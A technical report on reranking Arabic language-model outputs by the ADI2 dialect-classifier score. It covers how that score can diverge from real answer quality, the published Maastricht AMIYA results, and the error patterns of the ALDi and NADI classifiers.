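# Reranking model outputs by a dialect classifier's score, and how the score can be gamed

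## What is a dialect score, and why rank model outputs by it?

A dialect score is a classifier's numerical estimate of how close a text is to one spoken variety of a language. Researchers who build Arabic language models use such scores mostly to evaluate their systems. Some also use them to choose replies. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the classifier scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. They do this because language models often answer in formal written Arabic when asked for Moroccan or Syrian Arabic.

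### Standard and spoken Arabic

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but not all the same variety of it. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written variety. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists no native speakers of MSA. Children grow up with a local variety and learn MSA later in school, and people with little schooling may never be comfortable with it. The everyday spoken varieties are collectively called Dialectal Arabic (DA). Researchers usually label them by country, which is a simplification, since speech also varies within countries and neighbouring varieties overlap considerably.

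Varieties of Arabic can differ greatly. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) gives two simple sentences whose MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian versions have no word in common. It also cites an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian speakers understand each other about as well as Spanish and Romanian speakers do. A model that replies in MSA to a casual Egyptian message has written correct Arabic, but the reply sounds stiff and serves educated users better than others. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian.

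AL-QASIDA is a test suite designed to define DA proficiency for language models. It measures fidelity (whether the model produces the requested variety), understanding of DA prompts, quality of the DA the model writes, and translation between DA and MSA. Robinson and colleagues used it to test nine models on the varieties of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. Some prompts were in dialect and called for a reply in the same dialect, while others were in English and asked for a named variety.

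The models understood dialect better than they produced it, and they translated from DA into English better than from English into DA. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged answers from GPT-4o and Command-R+ to be fluent and responsive to the request, but mostly in the wrong variety. On the English prompts, GPT-4o was the only model with a fidelity score above 13%, and only for half the dialects.

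When models responded in the wrong variety, it was usually MSA. Scores for being dialectal at all and scores for being in the right dialect had a correlation of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.91 on dialect prompts. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the first score is a factor in the second, but Robinson and colleagues also read the responses and reached the same conclusion. They suspect the cause is the later stages of training, in which developers use mostly formal text to teach a model to follow instructions. The base version of Command-R+, which had not gone through those stages, kept to the dialect better, but it did so partly by copying the prompt and was poor at carrying out requests.

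These were models of 2024 (the paper itself, *AL-QASIDA*, reached print in July 2025), and the strongest models have since improved. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had models translate MSA dialogues into 13 national dialects. GPT-5's translations were, on average, exactly as dialectal as the human ones. Such models still have trouble producing the dialect of the right country. When the task was to continue a dialogue in a given dialect, an automatic language identifier matched the output to the requested country only 45% of the time for GPT-5 and 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the mismatches may be the identifier's errors, since it also failed to recognise about a quarter of the two models' MSA replies as MSA. Newer models still make some mistakes. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tested Claude Opus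 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on 31 prompts in Saudi dialect, needed an extra error category for language mixing.

Smaller open models often miss the requested dialect. Of the seven Arabic-centred models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Al Kautsar and colleagues tested, the best produced it 36% of the time and the worst under 2%. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) likewise found in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* that several multilingual models frequently fall back on MSA even when the prompt names a dialect. Yet most research teams only have the resources to adapt small open models. The 45 systems that six teams submitted to AMIYA, a 2026 competition on the dialects of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine, Syria and Saudi Arabia, were all of this kind. The organisers' baseline, an unadapted 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an average fidelity score of 11% for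 Egyptian and about 1% for Syrian (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026, *AMIYA Shared Task*).

### The ADI2 score

The fidelity score in both AL-QASIDA and AMIYA is ADI2, short for Arabic Dialect Identification and Dialectness. For an output *y* and a requested country *C*,

ADI2(*y*) = ALDi(*y*) × NADI(*y*)<sub>*C*</sub>

The first factor comes from ALDi, a model that estimates how dialectal a text is, in any dialect, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal. The second is the probability that the text belongs to country *C*, according to a classifier named after the Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification (NADI) competitions. The score needs both factors because ALDi would give a fully dialectal Egyptian answer a 1 even if the user wanted Moroccan. The NADI classifier, in turn, has no category for MSA, so it assigns even a perfectly formal sentence to some country.

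Robinson and colleagues derive the product from probability theory. They want the probability that *y* is dialectal and belongs to *C*, which is the product of the two separate probabilities if the events are independent. The derivation assumes this independence, and it treats ALDi as a probability although ALDi measures degree of dialectness.

Suppose someone asks, in English, for an explanation in Syrian Arabic of how to renew a passport, and the model writes three candidate answers. With invented but plausible values:

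| Candidate | ALDi | NADI (Syria) | ADI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct steps, in MSA | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| B: correct steps, in Syrian | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C: correct steps, in Egyptian | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

A low value on either factor lowers the product, so A and C have similarly low scores for different reasons. Because neighbouring dialects share many sentences, AL-QASIDA also has a regional score, which adds up the NADI probabilities of all the countries in the region before multiplying. If the classifier gave B another 0.30 for the other countries of the Levant, B's regional score would be 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

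A developer would want to raise a model's ADI2 score for two reasons. The score falls when the model lapses into MSA, which is the failure the developer wants to fix. It also doesn't require a reference answer written by a person for comparison. Most user questions have no such answer, especially in Syrian Arabic, but a developer can score any output with ADI2 by running two classifiers.

Translation metrics do not have that freedom. The usual one in this literature is chrF++, which Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, built by extending an earlier character-based score. It breaks the output and a human reference translation into sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words, and counts the overlap. Precision *P* is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall *R* is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. After averaging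 each over the sequence lengths, the score combines them so that recall has twice the weight of precision:

chrF++ = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

With *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.4, this gives 0.42, and with the values swapped it gives 0.48. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

Counting characters suits Arabic dialects, which have no standard spelling, because two spellings of a word still share most of their letters. But it only reduces the problem. Jon and colleagues had 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's Egyptian translations rated by hand, and the translations averaged 96 out of 100 for both accuracy and dialect. Across their Egyptian test sets, however, the model scored only 52 on chrF, the version without word sequences, because its good translations were worded differently from the reference.

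A high chrF++ score doesn't prove that an output is in dialect either. The AMIYA organisers note that their baseline scored well on chrF++ when translating into dialect, but its ADI2 score was extremely low. For Saudi Arabic, this is partly because the supposedly Saudi reference translations in the test data are very close to MSA.

### Choosing among candidates

Reranking means sampling several candidate outputs and choosing among them by a score computed afterwards. It has three steps:

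1. Sample. The model answers the same prompt *n* times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that the answers differ.
2. Score. A separate program gives each candidate a number.
3. Choose. The system returns one candidate and discards the rest.

Reranking leaves the model unchanged, which makes it attractive to anyone who cannot or does not want to retrain it. It only helps if the samples vary, and AL-QASIDA offers some reason to expect that they will. Robinson and colleagues tested whether features of the prompt, such as its length, genre and wording, predict whether a given model answers in dialect, and found none with a strong effect. They had conjectured that the outcome depends on chance in the sampling. If so, drawing more samples makes a dialectal answer more likely. A model that answers in dialect one time in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of producing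 at least one dialectal answer in 20 independent tries. Reranking cannot help a model that never answers in dialect, because it only chooses among the samples the model produces.

Best-of-*n*, the simplest kind of reranking, scores each candidate separately and returns the one with the highest score. In the passport example, best-of-3 by ADI2 returns candidate B.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with one another. It needs a function *u* that measures how similar two texts are, and chrF++ can serve, with one candidate in the role of the output and another in the role of the reference. Each candidate's score is its average similarity to the whole set:

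score(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *u*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The samples stand in for the missing reference. A candidate that agrees with most of them has a low expected loss (the "risk" in the name). MBR therefore favours the typical candidate, while best-of-*n* picks the extreme one. This difference matters a great deal when the model mostly writes MSA, because the typical candidate will be in MSA and the dialectal one will be the outlier.

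The literature does not always distinguish MBR decoding from best-of-n. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (Alali and Issam, 2026) describes its system as using MBR decoding, but the system samples 20 candidates, scores each independently by ADI2 and returns the top one, which this report calls best-of-20.

### The score as a proxy

ADI2 is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality someone wants. The person asking about the passport wants a useful answer in natural Syrian Arabic, and ADI2 measures two things that tend to go with part of that. Proxy gaming occurs when the proxy rises but the quality it stands for does not improve or gets worse. The term implies no intent, and a reranker that only sorts numbers can produce it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same general problem in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical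 regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it in order to control something.

The passport example could have a fourth candidate, D, a string of warm Syrian pleasantries that never mentions a passport. If D had an ALDi of 0.90 and a NADI probability of 0.80, its ADI2 would be 0.72, well ahead of B's, and best-of-4 would return it. The reranker would be working as designed, since D is the most Syrian of the four. In the AMIYA overview, Robinson and colleagues warn of similar real cases, in which systems reached high ADI2 scores by parroting the prompt or inserting dialect words into incoherent sentences.

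The ADI2 formula takes only the output and the name of a country as inputs. It doesn't use the prompt, so the score cannot measure adherence, meaning how far a response did what the prompt asked. In translation tasks, it doesn't use the source sentence either, so a mistranslation does not lower the score. For this reason, Jon and colleagues rate accuracy and dialect separately. The two ratings can differ widely, as with one of their models, EuroLLM-9B, which averaged 93 out of 100 for accuracy in Egyptian and 36 for dialect. A reranker that used only ADI2 would accept the reverse, an output with strong dialect and poor accuracy.

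The score also doesn't measure factual accuracy, because neither classifier checks a claim about passports against the facts. Fluency, or closeness to native writing, is less clear-cut. A classifier trained on real dialect text may well give some kinds of garbled text a lower score, but it wasn't trained to grade coherence, so an incoherent string of typical dialect words can still score well.

The user may not have wanted dialect at all. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs (2025)* suggests that the same person may prefer MSA for one purpose, the local variety for another, and English or French for a third. ADI2 takes the requested country as given, so it is a suitable measure only to the extent that the request reflects what the user wants.

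How far a dialect score diverges from quality seems to depend on the model and the dialect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) raised ADI2 differently, by adding a "dialect direction" to a model's internal activations during generation, at five increasing strengths. They had another language model judge the outputs for authenticity, coherence and fluency. In Moroccan Arabic, the judged quality fell at the higher strengths while ADI2 kept rising. In Egyptian Arabic, one of their two models showed no such divergence even at the highest strength.

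## What did reranking by a dialect score achieve in the published test?

The Maastricht University team in the AMIYA competition chose its outputs by ADI2 score, and in March 2026 Alali and Issam published results with and without that step. Reranking raised the average ADI2 on Moroccan prompts from 0.38 to 0.51, while chrF++ on translations into Moroccan fell from 0.44 to 0.40. The chosen outputs were more dialectal according to the classifiers' scores, but it is much less clear whether the answers got better, because nobody asked Moroccan speakers to compare them.

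### The Maastricht system

The team entered for Moroccan, Syrian and Saudi Arabic and trained a separate system for each. They started from JAIS-2, an open Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, and trained two adapters for it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed.

To teach the model what the dialect looks like, the team trained the first adapter to predict each next word in plain dialect text. For Moroccan, they used 10,000 sentences with no instructions. They trained the second adapter on 10,000 English–Moroccan sentence pairs, in both directions, with an instruction that named the direction, to tie Moroccan expressions to their meanings. The team then merged the two adapters with TIES-Merging, which discards the smallest weight changes, settles conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, and averages what remains.

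Each adapter mainly raised the score it was meant to raise. On Moroccan, the unadapted model had an ADI2 of 0.18 and a chrF++ of 0.31 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Training on dialect text alone raised these to 0.44 and 0.33, and training on translation alone raised them to 0.26 and 0.42. The merged model had 0.38 and 0.44, the best chrF++ of the four but a lower ADI2 than the model trained on dialect text alone. Reranking was meant to make the output more dialectal again.

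In this last step, the merged model randomly samples 20 candidates for each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest ADI2 score.

Alali and Issam call this best-of-20 step MBR decoding, perhaps because they ran it with a software library for that method. But Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues explain in *mbrs* (2024) that the library does MBR decoding only with metrics that need a reference text. For other metrics, such as ADI2, it does ordinary reranking.

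*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) cites the Maastricht system as earlier work on MBR for dialectal Arabic. A reader could easily take the Maastricht results as evidence about choosing the typical candidate, but the final system chose the extreme one.

Robinson and colleagues give another account in the AMIYA overview, where they write that the team used MBR "to ensemble different checkpoints", with ADI2 and chrF++ as objectives. Alali and Issam describe one merged model that generates all 20 candidates, and they use chrF++ only in a side experiment. Robinson and colleagues may have conflated the merging with the side experiment. Alali and Issam's description is safer to rely on because they built the system.

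### The Moroccan comparison

The side experiment compared standard decoding of the merged Moroccan model with selection among its sampled candidates by ADI2, chrF++ or both. Alali and Issam used AL-QASIDA's default test sets, which contain 400 dialect prompts and 400 sentence pairs for testing translation for each country. Robinson and colleagues made the prompts by inserting travel phrases, wiki text, tweets and song lyrics into instruction templates. The sentence pairs come from travel phrases and wiki text.

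| How the output was chosen | ADI2, dialect prompts | ADI2, translations | chrF++, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| By ADI2 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| By chrF++ | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| By ADI2 and chrF++ | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Selecting outputs by ADI2 raised ADI2 by about a third on both kinds of prompt. The gain of 0.13 on dialect prompts is too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were tested, since an average of 400 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.025. Fine-tuning and merging had raised ADI2 more, from 0.18 to 0.38.

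For 20 tries, though, 0.51 is a modest result. If each candidate had an independent 38% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0, the best of 20 would average almost exactly 1. An average of 0.51 means that for many prompts, none of the 20 candidates scored high. The model's answers to a given prompt may mostly be alike in how dialectal they are, which would count against the conjecture in AL-QASIDA that chance in the sampling determines how dialectal an answer is. It may also be that the classifiers rarely give good Moroccan text a score near 1.

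Selecting by both scores gave translations an ADI2 of 0.37, slightly above the 0.36 from selecting by ADI2 alone. With the same candidates, selecting by ADI2 alone should give the highest ADI2, so either the team drew fresh samples for each rule or the evaluation computed the score slightly differently from the reranker. In both cases, a difference of 0.01 in this table means very little.

Alali and Issam also don't say what standard decoding was, or at what temperature (the setting for how random the word choices are) they sampled the candidates. If standard decoding always took the most likely next word, then best-of-20 added random sampling as well as selection, and the comparison mixes their effects. Picking one of the 20 candidates at random would give a cleaner baseline. Its ADI2 may well have been below 0.38, in which case selection raised the score by more than the table suggests.

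### Did the translations keep their meaning?

Alali and Issam conclude that reranking by ADI2 recovers dialect "without sacrificing semantic grounding". Their only evidence on meaning is chrF++, which fell by 0.04, or about 9%. The drop more than cancelled the 0.02 gain from merging and left the system below the translation adapter alone, at 0.42. Elsewhere in the paper, they read higher chrF++ scores as better faithfulness to the source, so this drop should count as a loss of faithfulness.

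There are decent reasons to doubt that reading, however. A good dialectal translation may score low just because its wording differs from the reference. In addition, half of the test pairs come from FLORES-200, a benchmark of translated wiki text, and the AMIYA organisers found some of its dialect portions too close to MSA.

In a small experiment, *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (Nowshin, Porag and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can score higher on chrF++ while matching the requested dialect much less well. The team trained a model to translate into a requested dialect and compared it with NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model, which mostly defaulted to MSA. Their model scored 27.0 out of 100 on chrF++, and NLLB-200 scored 41.1. But GPT-5 rated their model's match to the requested dialect at 4.80 out of 5,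 compared with 1.0 for NLLB-200. GPT-5 was told to judge dialect and ignore meaning, so some of the 14-point chrF++ gap could still be due to mistranslation.

ADI2 probably didn't cause all of the Maastricht loss, since selecting by chrF++ also scored below standard decoding, at 0.42. If sampling lowered the score by about 0.02, choosing by ADI2 lowered it by only about another 0.02. The claim that meaning survived may be true, but the published figures don't establish it and are slight evidence against it. Accuracy ratings by bilingual readers, like those Jon and colleagues collected for Egyptian, would have settled the question.

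### Why did choosing by chrF++ not raise chrF++?

The third row of the table is surprising because a rule that selects by a metric should do well on that metric. With chrF++, the team presumably did use true MBR decoding, which compares each candidate with the other candidates instead of a human reference. Agreement with 19 other samples only roughly predicts agreement with a human translator.

The method can work. Deguchi and colleagues translated English into German with a small model and chose among 1,024 samples by chrF. The chosen outputs scored 54.2, against 52.8 for beam search, a standard method that looks for the most probable output. The samples were weaker than the beam search output, since the most probable single sample scored only 50.1. Selecting from 1,024 samples more than made up the difference, but selecting from 20 may not have. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding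 for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that the sampling method also matters a good deal for translation in general.

Alamr and colleagues had more success with agreement in Arabic dialects, but they used better candidates. Their system translated English conversations into 13 dialects, each time choosing from four finished translations, two of them by the same trained model with different prompts. It chose the one closest to the rest by spBLEU, another measure of overlap. This method scored 33.09, against 32.23 for the best of the four on its own. When seven more systems supplied translations for comparison only, the score rose to 33.49, and the selection beat each of the four in all 13 dialects. The test did not involve random samples from one model. Alamr and colleagues also note that a gain in spBLEU could mean more authentic dialect or just a closer match to one translator's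 wording, and they had no human ratings to tell which.

On dialect prompts, selecting by chrF++ cut the Maastricht system's ADI2 from 0.38 to 0.24. Alali and Issam suggest that chrF++ favours neutral or standard forms. This fits MBR's tendency to select the typical candidate. On translations, however, the same rule raised ADI2 slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30, which their explanation does not cover.

### The Syrian comparison

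Before choosing JAIS-2, the team compared it with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Syrian Arabic. They fine-tuned and merged both models in the same way and reranked both models' outputs by ADI2.

| Model | ADI2, dialect prompts | chrF++, translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| JAIS-2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Llama 3.2 had more than twice the dialect score of JAIS-2, but its translation score, a chrF++ of 0.14, was a third of JAIS-2's. Differences in wording from the reference translations cannot plausibly explain a score that low, so Llama 3.2's translations must have been poor, whatever their dialect. AMIYA's unadapted baseline, a larger Llama model, scored about 0.32 when translating English into Syrian on a similar test set.

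Alali and Issam read the ADI2 score of 0.78 as a sign of strong dialect and fluency, though ADI2 does not measure fluency. They then chose JAIS-2 because they also wanted reliable translation. They overruled the dialect score here because a second measure gave a conflicting result, but their final system uses the dialect score alone to choose among the 20 candidates.

The comparison is weak evidence about reranking itself, because the models differ in size and in how much Arabic they were trained on, and neither has Syrian scores without reranking. It does show that translations selected by ADI2 can have a very high dialect score and still be very bad.

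### What nobody measured

The test used ADI2 both to choose the outputs and to measure the improvement. The highest of 20 scores is never below their average, so best-of-20 beats a random pick on ADI2 on average, whatever the texts are like. For the dialect prompts, Alali and Issam report no other measure. The rise from 0.38 to 0.51 is consistent with better answers, but also with answers that were just as unhelpful and used more Moroccan vocabulary. For translation, chrF++ was a held-out metric (one not used in the selection), and it went down.

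The test also used only one number of candidates, 20. Five might have brought most of the gain in dialect with a quarter of the sampling. A hundred might have pushed ADI2 higher and chrF++ lower, because a larger set is more likely to include a candidate that is very dialectal but wrong. If one candidate in 50 is like this, a set of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 100 has an 87% chance. Results for several values of *n* would show whether the loss on chrF++ grows with *n* or stays at the level that sampling alone produces.

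Native speakers rated the finished system for AMIYA. They gave its Syrian and Saudi answers low marks for adherence, even though its ADI2 was the highest of any team's in both dialects. They never saw its answers without reranking, so their ratings don't show what effect reranking had.

An invented example shows what could have happened unnoticed. The system has three candidate translations of "The pharmacy closes at nine, so go before then" into Moroccan Arabic. The last column gives the share of the meaning that a bilingual reader would say has survived, a figure the reranker doesn't have.

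| Candidate | ALDi | NADI (Morocco) | ADI2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, close to MSA | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| B: Moroccan, with a minor slip | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| C: strongly Moroccan, but tells the reader that the pharmacy opens at nine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.30 |

The system returns C, and a customer arrives to find the pharmacy shut. Most Moroccans would have preferred B, and a rule that also scored meaning could have chosen it. Selecting by ADI2 fails here only because the model also wrote C. With just A and B to choose from, it would have picked B, which is far more dialectal than A and almost as accurate.

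Even chrF++ might not detect the mistake in C, which could share most of its words with a correct Moroccan translation and differ mainly in having "opens" for "closes" and "after" for "before". So a fall in chrF++ can understate the loss of meaning when a bad translation uses nearly the right words. It can also overstate the loss when a good translation uses other words.

### The cost in computation

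Alali and Issam report that their method makes the system several times slower and consider it less practical for real-time use. The model generates 20 answers instead of one, and the two classifiers behind ADI2 then process each answer. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still produces about 20 times as much text.

Scoring time grows in proportion to the number of candidates in best-of-*n*, but with the square of that number in MBR decoding, because the program compares every candidate with every other. With 20 candidates that is at most 400 comparisons, which is quick for a metric that only counts characters and words. With 1,024 it is over a million, and choosing by chrF took Deguchi and colleagues about 37 seconds per sentence on a 32-core processor. A shortcut that pools the candidates' character counts cut this to 1.6 seconds with no loss in chrF.

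Adding a dialect direction to the model's activations, as Elozeiri and colleagues did, takes much less compute than reranking because the model writes only one answer. They timed it on 30 prompts with ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-centred model, steering it towards Egyptian. The steered answers took 17% more time on average, mainly because they were longer, and they found no significant increase in the time per token.

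## What does the dialect classifier measure, and where does it err?

The two classifiers behind ADI2 were trained on short texts posted online. They separate dialect from MSA fairly well but are much less reliable at separating neighbouring dialects, partly because many sentences are normal in several countries.

### How ALDi scores dialectness

In *ALDi*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2023) built the first classifier from 127,835 sentences on the websites of an Egyptian, a Jordanian and a Saudi newspaper. Most were readers' comments. At least three people had rated each sentence as MSA, a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. The team converted these ratings to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and averaged them for each sentence. One comment, formal except for its opening word, "bravo", had ratings of 0, 0 and 1/3, so its score was 0.11. They then fine-tuned MARBERT, an Arabic model of a type often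 used to classify text, to predict the average.

On held-out comments, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.19. Some of that error comes from disagreement among the raters, who agreed only moderately with one another. The model gave clearly higher scores to Moroccan and Tunisian translations of the Bible than to an MSA translation, although its training data contained hardly any Moroccan or Tunisian Arabic.

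Some dialect features raise the score much more than others. When Keleg and colleagues rewrote an MSA sentence meaning "the girl is not saying the truth" with Egyptian negation, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.9. Rewriting another sentence with an Egyptian passive raised its score only to 0.36. Switching between masculine and feminine changed the scores of some Egyptian sentences by up to 0.3, although gender does not indicate dialect. So a reranker may rank a candidate higher just because it contains a negated verb.

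ALDi seems better at telling dialect from MSA than at measuring degrees of dialect. *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024) tested it on tweets rated by speakers from nine countries. Its typical error was 0.218, compared with 0.236 for always answering 0.67. The test was hard for the model because nearly all the tweets were dialectal and the raters used a more detailed scale. But a reranker has a similar task when all its candidates are in dialect.

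Speakers also differ in how dialectal they find the same sentence. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, compared ratings from 33 people in 11 countries. For sentences valid in both regions, raters from the Maghreb (here Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) gave scores on average 0.13 lower than Levantine raters did. ALDi was trained on the comment pages of newspapers outside the Maghreb, so it may overestimate how dialectal a text feels to a Moroccan.

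### How the NADI model assigns a country

The second classifier, the baseline system from the 2024 NADI competition, is also a fine-tuned MARBERT. It was trained on 1,000 tweets from each of 18 countries. Each tweet is labeled with only one country, the one where its author seemed to live, so a tweet by an Egyptian in Kuwait would count as Kuwaiti. When Abdul-Mageed and colleagues had speakers check a newer set of dialectal tweets with labels of this kind, 95% of those from Egypt were valid Egyptian Arabic, but only 49% of those from Tunisia were valid Tunisian.

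For each text, the model computes a number *z* for every country, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

NADI(*y*)<sub>*C*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*C*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The 18 probabilities add up to 1, so a text can only gain probability for one country by losing it for others. This makes sense for guessing where a tweet came from, but it works badly as a measure of whether a text is good Syrian Arabic, because a sentence can be both good Syrian and good Jordanian Arabic.

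*Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) gives the example of "Where is the station?", which translators from 12 countries, including Syria, translated into identical Arabic. If the NADI model divided its probability evenly among the 12, this flawless Syrian sentence would have a NADI probability of 0.08, and its ADI2 could be no higher. Such shared wording may be one reason the best of 20 Moroccan candidates in the Maastricht test averaged only 0.51.

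The topic of a text can also affect its label. In the 2021 NADI data, 52 of the 66 tweets that mention Lebanon are labelled as Lebanese. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues warn that models trained on such data can learn to associate place names with dialects. If the model in ADI2 has learned this association, a reranker might rank an answer about passports higher because it keeps mentioning Syria.

### What does multiplying the scores assume?

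Robinson and colleagues derived ADI2 by assuming that dialectness and country are independent. The product is also correct without that assumption if its second factor is the probability of the country given that the text is dialectal. The NADI model's output is arguably already that probability, since the model has no MSA category.

In practice, however, the two scores are not independent. Keleg and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between a sentence's rated dialectness and the number of countries where it was valid. Strongly dialectal sentences tend to belong to few countries, so they can reach a high NADI probability more easily. Mildly dialectal sentences tend to belong to many, so they score low on both factors. Suppose one sentence has an ALDi of 0.4 and a NADI probability split evenly among eight countries, while another has an ALDi of 0.9 and a NADI probability of 0.9.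 Their ADI2 scores would be 0.05 and 0.81. The second sentence's ALDi is a little over twice the first's, but its ADI2 score is about 16 times as high.

Both classifiers are also versions of MARBERT, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Which factor matters more depends on the outputs. In AL-QASIDA, the very high correlation between ADI2 and ALDi suggests that ALDi drove the score almost alone. Most outputs there were in MSA, and when ALDi is near zero, the product is near zero for any country. A reranker working with a model that already writes dialect has different candidates:

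| Candidate | ALDi | NADI (Syria) | ADI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

With these invented values, the country classifier's score determines the outcome, and the least dialectal of the three candidates wins. So a rise in ADI2 from a very low level probably means the model has stopped writing MSA. Once most candidates are in dialect, the choice among them depends more on the country classifier, which is the less reliable of the two classifiers.

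### How often is the country wrong?

Two tests gave rather different results. Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026), in *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, ran the NADI model on about 200 held-out sentences per dialect from the AMIYA training data. Keleg and Magdy had earlier trained a model in the same way, also on the 2023 NADI tweets, and tested it on tweets from all 18 countries. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts assigned to a dialect that belong to it) and recall (the share of a dialect's texts that the model finds).

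| Dialect | NADI model, AMIYA sentences | Similar model, tweets from 18 countries | The same, after speakers checked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Moroccan | 0.80 | not checked | not checked |
| Palestinian | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Saudi | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Syrian | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The gap for Syrian is probably large because the AMIYA sentences included no Lebanese or Jordanian, neighbouring dialects that the model could mistake for Syrian. AMIYA covered only five dialects and MSA, while the other test included both Lebanese and Jordanian. A score of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell Syrian from Lebanese.

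A better classifier for these five dialects is possible. Gollapalli and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on about 300,000 sentences, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.83 for Saudi to 0.94 for Palestinian. Its test was easier, though, because it had six labels instead of 18 and the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences.

The NADI model's weakness in Palestinian may also have affected the AMIYA results. No system averaged above 13.3% ADI2 for Palestinian, while the best Moroccan score was 70.1%. The systems may well have written worse Palestinian than Moroccan, but scores for different dialects are not comparable if the classifier recognises one much better than another.

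The last column of the table shows that many of the model's supposed errors are valid labels. Keleg and Magdy asked native speakers of seven dialects to check tweets that the model had assigned to their dialect, contrary to the official label. The speakers judged 325 of the 490 tweets (66%) to be valid in that dialect. The true share may be somewhat lower, since Keleg and Magdy note that Arabic speakers tend to claim too many sentences for their own dialect.

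This finding reflects well on the classifier but not on ADI2. If a sentence is valid in both Syria and Jordan and the classifier predicts Jordan, the prediction is defensible. But the sentence then gets a low Syrian probability, so a reranker selecting for Syrian Arabic will pass over a good candidate.

### Sentences that belong to several countries

Keleg and Magdy work out how much this overlap limits a classifier that must choose one country. If *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of sentences valid in *n* dialects, and the official label is one of these dialects at random, the best accuracy anyone can expect is

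*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>/2 + *s*<sub>3</sub>/3 + …

If 40% of sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the limit is 80% (60% plus half of 40%). The same limit applies to the average NADI probability of flawless dialect text if the model divides its probability evenly among the valid countries.

AL-QASIDA's regional score reduces the problem. For "Where is the station?", the four Levantine countries together would have 4/12 of the probability, so the upper limit on a Syrian answer's score would rise from 0.08 to 0.33. That is still low, because a sentence can also be valid in more than one region. Of the 978 dialectal sentences that Keleg and colleagues studied in 2025, 56% were valid in more than one of five regions, and 12% were valid in all five. The regional score can also give a purely Lebanese answer the maximum score when the request was for Syrian.

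A more thorough solution is multi-label identification, in which the classifier decides separately for each country whether someone from there could have written the sentence. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues collected such judgements from speakers and compared them with the NADI model's output. The model's first choice was usually valid, with a precision of 77%, but it found only 18% of the cases in which a sentence was valid in a country. Its F1 score was 0.27, below the 0.37 of random guessing. Accepting the most likely countries until their combined probability reached 90% raised the F1 score to 0.45.

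Developers training a classifier for Egyptian Arabic usually use tweets from other countries as examples of what is not Egyptian, but some of those tweets could also be Egyptian. In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026), Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues picked 50 such tweets that their classifier had trouble learning to reject. An Egyptian speaker accepted 47 of them as possible Egyptian.

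The team therefore made new labels, using GPT-4o for moderately dialectal sentences and 18 separate yes-or-no classifiers for those that were close to MSA or strongly dialectal. The resulting model, LahjatBERT, had an F1 of 0.69 on 1,000 sentences judged by speakers of 11 dialects, compared with 0.47 for the NADI model with the 90% rule. Most of the improvement came from recall, which rose from 40% to 76%.

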